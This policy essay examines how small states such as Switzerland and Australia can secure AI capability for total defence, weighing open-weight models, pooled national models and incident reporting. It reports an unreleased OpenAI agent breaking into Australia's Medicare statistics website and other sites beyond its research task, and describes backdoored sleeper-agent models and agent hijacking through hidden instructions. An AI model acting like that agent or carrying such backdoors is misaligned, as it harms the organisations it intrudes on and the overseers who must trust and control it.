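Thomas Schulthess, the director of CSCS, told Netzwoche in *Wie das CSCS und Apertus die KI-Zukunft der Schweiz sichern* (2026) that a country can be digitally sovereign but not autonomous. His engineers learned this while training Apertus. A fault in the GPU driver, the software that operates the chips, made performance unpredictable, and they had to turn off the feature responsible. They could work around a second, memory-related problem, but fully solving it required a new driver.

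A foreign government can also limit the supply of chips. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration announced caps on how many advanced AI chips most countries could buy. The caps would have applied to Switzerland, Singapore and Estonia but not to Finland, Sweden or Taiwan. The Trump administration abandoned the rule that May, before companies had to comply. A chip ban would leave a small state more time to respond than a ban on a model, since chips it already owns keep working for years.

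Owning a data centre helps only if it has spare capacity. Alps has been full since it opened, partly because of Apertus. In a crisis the Swiss government would have to take capacity from other users, some of whom, such as weather forecasters, would be doing essential work. Finland decides in peacetime which telecoms customers matter most, and a national computer needs a similar ranking of its users.

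The most valuable thing Switzerland has gained from Apertus may be its trained staff. Estonia found in 2017 that only a handful of people fully understood its ID card. Switzerland now has dozens who have trained a large model, found its faults and repaired the system that runs it. They could do the same for a better model that someone else built.

### Downloading a better model

Open-weight models offer a small state much more capability than Apertus at almost no cost. According to SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up*, the best of them matched GPT-4o in late 2024, about seven months after OpenAI released it. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) reports that they trailed closed models in general ability by an average of four months during the first months of 2026.

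The lag is longer in cyber skills. In October 2026 Epoch AI put GLM-5.3, the strongest open-weight model on its cyber index, six to seven months behind. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, judged that the model's predecessor, GLM-5.2, released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai, had cyber skills similar to those of a closed model from February. But in its full assessment, CAISI rated GLM-5.2 as "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models.

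A few months can matter a lot when AI abilities improve in jumps. GPT-5.6 Sol never got into AISI's Zero Energy network, but GPT-6 Astra, released a few months later, got in on every completed run. A defender using a model from summer 2026 might therefore miss weaknesses that an attacker using an autumn model could exploit.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot released in October, comes closest to the closed models. The testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points for general ability, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 with 58, and Moonshot charges half as much as Anthropic does for Opus, according to Willison, a programmer who writes about AI models. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, The Next Web reported. This probably makes the model somewhat less useful to defenders looking for flaws in their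 own software.

At about the same time, the French company Mistral released the weights of Large 4, a trillion-parameter model. Its main attraction for a European government is that its developer is neither American nor Chinese. Each agency would have to test whether the model is good enough for a particular job.

Running such a model takes far less computing than training it. If engineers compress each parameter of Kimi K3 to half a byte, a common practice, the model takes up 1.4 terabytes. The GPUs in Alps hold 96 gigabytes each, so one copy would need 15 of them, or perhaps 20 with working memory. Each copy can serve many people at once. A hundred copies would take up about a fifth of Alps, and a rich small state could afford to buy that many GPUs. Large 4 would need roughly a third as many GPUs per copy.

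Small models may suit total defence even better. In August 2026 Alibaba's Qwen 3.8, with only 27 billion parameters, scored the same as GPT-5.6 Luna on Artificial Analysis's index, and one point less than GLM-5.2, according to Willison (2026). Compressed in the same way, it fits on a good desktop graphics card, so a hospital or town council could keep a copy in the building and use it when the internet is down. The index score is only a rough guide to how well it would do there, so staff would need to test it on their own work first.

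### The trouble with Chinese models

Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Running a downloaded model on a disconnected computer removes the risk that it sends data to China, which is a common fear, but hidden behaviour is harder to rule out. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic deliberately trained a model to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and code with security holes when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. A developer or a spy could plant something similar in a published model, and a user who didn't know the trigger might test it for months without noticing.

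No one has shown that a leading Chinese model contains such a trap. But the security firm CrowdStrike reported in November 2025 that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 wrote code with serious flaws more often when the request mentioned subjects sensitive in Beijing, such as Tibet. The firm thought this might be an accidental effect of political training. The flaws would be just as dangerous for Taiwan's government whether or not they were intended.

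Another danger is agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page and an AI agent obeys them. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 may resist this better than other Chinese models it had tested, but that the model's safeguards do not stop it from helping to develop cyberattacks.

A careful state could let a Chinese model read alerts and suggest repairs while people or another model check its code and control what it can change. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, so at least one defender under attack thought the benefit was worth the risk. For the most sensitive systems, Apertus has the advantage that outsiders can examine its training data, although at 15 trillion tokens there is too much for anyone to read in full.

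### Four possible futures

How much a lag of some months matters depends on where AI is heading. Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, advise middle powers, meaning states with real influence that are neither the United States nor China, to watch two variables. One is the speed of progress at the frontier. The other is what they call the "frontier premium", meaning how far the top models are ahead of free or inexpensive ones. Together they give four scenarios:

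- Chokepoint World has fast progress and a large gap. A few companies hold systems that others can't copy, and Washington has both the means and the motive to restrict them.
- Tiered Access fits slow progress and a large gap.
- Transform or Die fits fast progress and a small gap.
- Adopt for Advantage fits slow progress and a small gap.

For office work and translation, late 2026 looks most like the Transform or Die scenario, since good open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only months. Cyber defence is closer to Chokepoint World, because open-weight models lag further behind, abilities have improved in jumps, and in June the American government briefly cut off foreign access to two of the strongest models.

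### National and pooled models

A national model of Apertus's size does little to secure frontier abilities in any of the four scenarios. It is too weak if the gap is large, and the state can download a better one if the gap is small. Such a model can still help train staff, serve local languages and handle confidential documents, which are good reasons to spend tens of millions on it but weak reasons to spend billions.

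Anton Leicht, a Carnegie fellow, told Tom Reed in an interview that a group of allied democracies could pool their money to build frontier models for about $500 billion over four years. That is $125 billion a year, about three times what Anthropic currently spends on computing, and the total equals about half of Switzerland's annual economic output. Leicht would give the work to a company with great autonomy. He compares the expense to buying a warplane, which also never earns back its cost. *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* lists American tariffs, an end to intelligence sharing and a block on Nvidia chips among the project's likely difficulties.

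A pooled model would be most valuable in Chokepoint World, where money cannot buy access. But American retaliation would also be most likely there, and four years might be too long to wait. If the gap were small, the members would have spent heavily on a model little better than one they could download for free. A small state would also have to rely on its partners. Estonia might trust a French or German government more than an American one, but it would still need rules on who gets the model first in a crisis.

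### Leverage and adoption

Leicht suggests that the coalition could counter retaliation by threatening to withhold parts of the chip supply chain, such as machines from the Dutch company ASML. Winter-Levy considers such leverage most useful where AI poses the greatest risks to middle powers. It also requires little spending if a country already has the right company. Switzerland has VAT Group, which makes most of the vacuum valves in the world's chipmaking equipment. But withholding valves would hurt Taiwanese and European manufacturers as well as American ones, and customers would start looking for another supplier as soon as they heard the threat.

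A state without such a company could try to create leverage. Forethought, a research organisation, suggests hosting secure data centres for frontier companies in return for guaranteed access, using their models so widely that cutting the country off becomes expensive, and buying shares in them. Singapore uses Claude heavily and its sovereign fund has invested in Anthropic, yet neither gave it priority access. A data centre might work better because the company would depend on the host's electricity and permits. Finland and Sweden have more to offer here than Singapore because they have plenty of power and a cold climate. Even then, the company could not guarantee access if its own government forbade it.

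Other governments prefer to align closely with one of the AI superpowers. Chatham House cites the United Arab Emirates, which has invested heavily in American AI, as an example. It says alignment brings speed and access without the full cost of innovation, but leaves the junior partner exposed if the superpower's priorities change.

In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) argue that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. Fast adoption is the cheapest strategy to begin and the best one in both small-gap scenarios. It is riskier when the gap is large, because a hospital that has rebuilt its work around one American model loses more when that model becomes unavailable. In *Import imperatives*, Leicht warns that a country that assumes AI will be available somewhere could end up scrambling for access at the last minute.

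A small state can reduce this risk by adopting tools that work with more than one model and regularly switching them to a stored open-weight model as an exercise. The quality of its services would drop somewhat during the exercise, but the state would learn which ones fail. This approach is useful in all four scenarios and needs no coalition.

### Which defensive tasks need the best model

Defenders need the best model available to find unknown software flaws, because an attacker with a stronger one may find flaws they missed. A state has to do this search itself for software that only its own agencies use, but it may not need permanent access to such a model. A few weeks with a frontier model could be enough to search the code of a population register, and the repairs would remain if access ended. New code would need another search. Testing whether a well-protected network can keep out the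 strongest attackers also requires a model as strong as theirs.

It is less clear what a defender needs while an AI agent is inside the network. Zero Energy had no active defenders, so AISI's results don't show whether a somewhat weaker model could have stopped the intrusion. A weaker model might still do well because it would start with information about the network and the authority to disconnect machines, both of which an intruder lacks at first.

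Many other tasks don't need a frontier model. Open-weight models can help to sort alerts, list forgotten servers, decide which patches to install first and translate warnings. They are also a reasonable defence against common criminals, since Britain's NCSC attributed November's rise in AI-assisted attacks largely to free hacking software and cheap models.

Public information in a crisis is simple text, but it is a hard case because a mistake about which hospital is open could lead to deaths. Liip scored how closely answers kept to the source documents. In everyday use, Apertus scored 0.56 out of 1 and Luna 0.84, although refusals to answer lowered the scores. When asked who the mayor of Zurich was, the old version had named the previous mayor, while the new one responded that the name wasn't in its documents. In an emergency, such a refusal is better than an outdated answer, provided it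 comes with a telephone number.

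## Australia: adopting total defence, and a breach by an AI agent

Most of the countries described so far inherited total defence or are rebuilding it. Australia, a middle power of about 28 million people, would have to adopt it from other countries. In 2026 the Australian Army's research centre published a study of whether that is feasible. In June that year, an AI agent belonging to OpenAI broke into an Australian government health website, an incident total defence planners had never prepared for. The government found out only because OpenAI told it almost three months later.

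### What the Army's study recommends

*Towards Total Defence* (Jones and Maher, 2026) reviews published research on Finland, Sweden, Estonia, Lithuania and Singapore, and compares their strategy, organisation, laws and public involvement. Jones and Maher chose these countries because their total defence systems are mature, varied and well documented. The paper doesn't state official policy or propose a finished Australian model. As a literature review, it also can't show whether Australians would accept new duties or what those duties would cost.

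They draw a different lesson from each country. Finland shows the value of uninterrupted planning, stockpiles and duties that apply to everyone. Sweden shows that a country can rebuild civil preparedness on a large scale. In Estonia, volunteers and strong digital systems partly make up for a small population. Lithuania has put mobilisation and civil resistance into law, which is useful but causes friction. Singapore's central direction suits a small, exposed state. All five have clear roles, frequent exercises, close ties with companies and supporting legislation.

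Australia would need total defence for a different purpose, because it has no land border to defend. About 99 percent of its trade by volume travels by sea, and it depends on undersea cables, satellites and imported fuel. An adversary could put pressure on all of these without landing troops. Jones and Maher therefore want a version of total defence that keeps the country running under coercion while its allies mobilise.

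Their most concrete proposal is a National Security of Supply and Resilience Council, which resembles Finland's arrangements. The council would set targets for reserves of fuel and spare parts, and standards for local power networks that can run when cut off from the grid. It could make companies share information and join exercises. It would also decide in advance how the government may call on a company in an emergency, how much the government will pay, and who is liable if something goes wrong. Australia has done something similar for fuel. A 2021 package supports the two remaining refineries and requires minimum stocks.

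Jones and Maher would also build on organisations that Australians already join, such as rural fire services, state emergency services and surf lifesaving clubs. Volunteers could take on communications, logistics and first response, and a new cyber reserve could help before and during attacks. Trusted community groups would give households preparedness guides in many languages.

### Obstacles in Australia

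Australia is a federation whose states run the police, fire and ambulance services, schools and most public health. The national government, known as the Commonwealth, is responsible for defence and can offer strategy and money, but it would need the states to carry out its plan. Overlapping responsibilities have already caused friction during large bushfires, so the plan would also need common standards and exercises that cross state borders.

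Private companies, many of them foreign-owned, control much of Australia's critical infrastructure. Jones and Maher find that Australia has weaker means of compelling these companies than the Nordic and Baltic states do, and no modern law for mobilising the whole of society. But owners of critical infrastructure must already report serious cyber incidents, and the government can intervene in their systems as a last resort.

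Australia's lack of conscription matters less for AI-enabled threats than for territorial defence. Australia last conscripted men in 1972, and Jones and Maher expect strong opposition to any return. But hospitals can keep backups and practise working with paper records without conscripts. Australia would lack Singapore's supply of reservists with cyber skills, and volunteers might fill only part of that gap.

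Public consent is probably the hardest obstacle. Finns share a long border with Russia. Australians live far from any likely invader, and their trust in institutions has fallen since the pandemic. People join rural fire brigades because they have seen fires, and a threat they have not seen may not motivate them in the same way. Australians do worry about AI, but that does not mean they are willing to train for a crisis. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026) cites an August 2026 survey in which 44 percent of respondents saw AI as a risk and 17 percent as an opportunity.

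### Does total defence make a country more resilient?

Jones and Maher conclude that total defence works when a country treats it as "a national operating system, not a bolt-on". But they studied only five countries, all of which had kept, adopted or revived it, and none has had to defend its territory under its present system. The cases show how well these states prepare, but they are weaker evidence of how the states would perform.

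Robert Burrell and John Collison tried to measure the effect in an article for the Irregular Warfare Initiative, comparing figures from around 2013 and around 2023 for the same five countries and Taiwan. The 2025 Small Wars Journal item on total defence and resilience summarises their work.

Burrell and Collison see a correlation between adopting total defence and growing trust in government, but the figures fit that idea poorly. Over the decade, trust rose by 21 percent in Finland, 18.4 percent in Estonia and 15.7 percent in Lithuania, and fell by 6.1 percent in Sweden. Finland had the largest rise, but it already had total defence and had never given it up. Sweden was rebuilding its system while trust fell. For Taiwan, they used approval ratings, which rose from 10 percent to over 70 percent between 2014 and 2024, but different parties were in power in those two years.

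The measure of resilience was the average of six World Bank indicators, covering accountability, political stability, government effectiveness, regulation, the rule of law and corruption. The average for the six countries changed by only about 1 percent. Estonia, Lithuania and Taiwan improved, Finland and Sweden slipped, and Singapore stayed about the same. The Fragile States Index, which has twelve indicators and leaves out Taiwan, changed by less than 1 percent.

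This doesn't show that total defence fails. Several of these countries already scored near the top, so they had little room to improve, and such broad indices are a poor measure of emergency preparedness. Six countries are also too few to reveal anything but a very large effect, and Burrell and Collison didn't compare them with similar countries without the doctrine.

Even a clear rise would be hard to interpret. Rich, well-governed states can afford stockpiles and exercises, and citizens who trust their government are more willing to take part. Burrell and Collison acknowledge that high resilience may be one reason governments choose total defence. Russia's attacks on Ukraine could also have led governments to revive the doctrine and citizens to rally around their government, without either change causing the other. A better test would compare municipalities in one country that began training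 in different years, and measure how quickly each restored its services in an unannounced exercise.

Burrell and Collison write that total defence "proved its value in 2022" in Ukraine, but Ukraine passed its law on national resistance only in 2021, so the state had little time to carry it out. Volunteers who had organised since 2014, the regular army, foreign help and Russian mistakes all contributed to Ukraine's success.

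Estonia, Singapore and Taiwan have adopted total defence even though they are more divided by ethnicity, language and religion than most countries. This is encouraging for Australia, where Jones and Maher worry that having many languages and diasporas gives an adversary more divisions to exploit. Burrell and Collison think a shared sense of threat matters more than these divisions, and Australia has less of it.

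### Cost, militarisation and the citizen's burden

Total defence is expensive because a country pays for supplies and skills that it hopes never to use. The assets of Finland's supply agency are worth about €350 per resident. The same per person in Australia would come to nearly €10 billion, before any spending on training or backup systems. Supporters can reply that fuel, generators and rehearsed plans are also useful in fires, floods and pandemics. This is a good argument for civil preparedness in Australia, which has many natural disasters, but weaker for the military parts of the doctrine.

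Cyber security mandates may also put the cost on the wrong organisations. The Australian opinion piece *a harder target* objects that they shift it to those least able to pay. It cites a government review which conceded that compliance reporting takes scarce cyber staff away from improving defences and responding to incidents. It proposes that the Commonwealth provide the protection itself and accept liability if an automated change shuts down, for example, a treatment plant at night. Small councils would benefit, but the Commonwealth would need standing authority to act on thousands of networks it doesn't own.

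Critics also fear that total defence militarises civil life. Jones and Maher propose that soldiers speak at public forums, support resilience programmes in schools and universities, and help counter disinformation. An army that helps judge what is disinformation could easily become involved in domestic politics. Jones and Maher reply that Finland and Sweden use their armies to support civilian authorities "without militarising society", and that the Australian Army should assist civilian bodies without taking charge of them. But they don't say how they would measure militarisation, and a critic could cite Finland's conscription of nearly all young men as an example.

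Singapore's laws strengthen the critics' case. Jones and Maher list the Internal Security Act, which allows detention without trial, among the legal foundations of Singapore's total defence, and note that the country's laws often put security ahead of individual rights. Australia could copy Singapore's exercises without these laws, but the exercises might achieve less in a freer country if Singapore's unity in a crisis depends partly on the laws. For Australia, Jones and Maher recommend a legal review, bipartisan support and open debate before the government imposes any new duties.

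Another objection is that governments use the language of shared responsibility to pass their own duties to citizens. Finland asks households to keep supplies for 72 hours, which is easier for a family with a spare room and savings than for someone who is poor, ill or living in a hostel. The best reply is that households that can manage alone leave rescuers free to help those who can't. That holds only if the state reaches those people first, so a government that tells citizens what to store should also tell them what it will provide and by when. The objection is stronger in cybersecurity, because no household can repair a flaw in a government website.

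### The Medicare breach

Early on June 19, Australian time, OpenAI was evaluating an unreleased model that lacked the usual safeguards of its public products. The model was working as an agent on a research task about medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website with figures on Australia's national health insurance, and retrieved public and non-public data, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The AI Incident Database adds that the agent wrote files to an internal server.

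OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patient records, personal information or login details, and Australian officials knew of none either. Some news reports overstated the incident by saying that the agent had breached the country's health database.

OpenAI discovered the breach while reviewing old tests and training runs, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages, tabled in parliament on November 23, show how the news then spread.

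| Date (Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent breaks into the website | 0 |
| August 12 | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the website | 83 |
| September 11 | The agency's cybersecurity staff find the email | 84 |
| September 15 | They confirm that the flaw exists | 88 |
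| About September 19 | The prime minister's office and the national cyber coordinator learn of it | 92 |
| September 23 | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public | 96 |

OpenAI caused most of the delay, but the government added to it. The company sent its email at 2:42 a.m. to an address for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. The government's proposed AI rules were already public on September 18, before the news reached the prime minister's office. The rules could require companies to report "rogue AI" incidents, according to *AI companies would need to report 'rogue' incidents under proposed laws* (cmwlsn, 2026).

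On October 6 a parliamentary committee questioned Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, in Sydney. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had declined to appear. Kwon apologised and said the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts. He said it had learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). OpenAI confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state government websites, and it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving them. Anthropic, Meta and Google have also disclosed that their AI systems hacked other organisations.

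The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet led a separate government review, in which Services Australia helped judge its own response. On November 10 the government accepted all 18 recommendations but withheld the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The full text, since published as the department's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, calls both the timing and the method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate.

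Albanese also announced a new AI safety regulator, mandatory reporting of breaches and independent checks of frontier models, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). Legislation is due in 2027. The government will consider a "failure to prevent" offence as well. Such offences punish a company for not taking adequate precautions, so a prosecutor wouldn't have to prove that anyone at OpenAI intended the break-in.

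### An incident without an enemy

Total defence assumes an adversary. Jones and Maher describe its purpose as "deterrence by denial", which means convincing an adversary that an attack would gain too little to be worth attempting. OpenAI had not decided to attack Australia, so there was no decision to deter. Official Australian advice published less than three weeks after the breach also assumed an adversary. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* (2026) describes what "malicious actors" may do with AI.

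Ordinary precautions would still have helped, because fixing the flaw would have kept out both a spy and a stray AI agent. Kwon called the breach "not super-sophisticated", which suggests a hostile group could have done it too. The government has since ordered departments to urgently review their outdated systems, according to CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026).

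The absence of an enemy caused more trouble in the response. The review found that Australia had designed and tested its procedures for malicious attacks. Officials were unsure whether this was a new kind of incident, so they didn't consider its wider implications early. The agency's staff sensibly checked and repaired a reported flaw, but nobody told the people who would have to judge the significance of a break-in by a foreign company's AI.

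The source was also a company from Australia's closest ally. A government can respond to a hostile state by expelling diplomats or imposing sanctions with its allies, but Australia wants OpenAI's investment and cooperation. The review recommends encouraging frontier companies to set up research and safety work in the country to "maximise leverage" over them. A local laboratory would give the regulator staff to question and premises to inspect, but a heavy penalty could then put local jobs at risk.

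Australia also depended on OpenAI for information about the breach. Kwon agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered it without OpenAI's email. Total defence relies on people recognising an attack, but Services Australia had not noticed this one for almost three months. The agency could examine its own servers, but only OpenAI had the full record of what the agent had tried and where else it had been. OpenAI was reporting its own mistake, so it had a reason to play it down, unlike the researchers who warned Estonia about its ID cards in 2017.

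Total defence does offer a way to shorten delays like the nine days the news took to reach the prime minister's office. Finland's exercises train officials and companies to pass on incomplete information and to know whom to call. Services Australia had reason to practise this, because an earlier audit, *Management of cyber security incidents*, found that it was not well placed to keep operating or recover after a significant cyber incident. The agency agreed to ten recommendations, according to ANAO, the national audit office.

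### The request for real-time notification

Other governments saw that the same thing could happen to them. On October 13 K. Shanmugam, Singapore's coordinating minister for national security, said that Singapore and other countries had asked the major AI companies for full and immediate information about such incidents. Chee (2026), in *S’pore asks AI firms for full transparency after Australian government hack*, reports that Shanmugam had met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Amazon, and attended a roundtable with officials from Australia, Estonia, Finland, China, the United States and other countries. "We need to know something when it happens," Shanmugam said, adding that governments needed to know exactly what had happened, as far as the companies knew.

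The companies agreed to the principle but not to a common rule. Shanmugam said they had "expressed an attitude of cooperation" and called the talks "a work in progress". Individual companies have gone a little further. OpenAI told the Australian inquiry that it would now notify affected parties immediately, and Anthropic said it would do so "within a matter of days or sooner". Both said they would welcome mandatory reporting in Australia. None of this settles what counts as an incident, how much a company must disclose, or what happens if it reports late.

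A reporting deadline would also have solved only part of the problem. If OpenAI had been required to report the breach within 24 hours of recording it, Australia would have learned of it about four weeks sooner, but would still have waited up to 54 days for the company to notice the breach. Companies can report breaches in real time only if they monitor their agents in real time, and OpenAI was searching old records. By October it was spending more than $500,000 a day reviewing about 50 petabytes of data.

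Until companies can do this, a lack of reports is not very reassuring. Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development, told Parliament on October 6 that government agencies had received no reports of attacks by unsupervised AI agents. Services Australia could have given the same answer in August. Tan Kiat How, the senior minister of state, said the next day that Singapore "cannot just wait for other people to tell us that they are hacking us" and that its organisations had to protect themselves.

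Governments can improve how they receive reports from AI companies without the companies' agreement. Each government could give the companies a single contact point, staffed at all hours, and decide in advance who must be told about a report the same day. This would cost little, and in Australia it could have avoided most of the nine-day delay.
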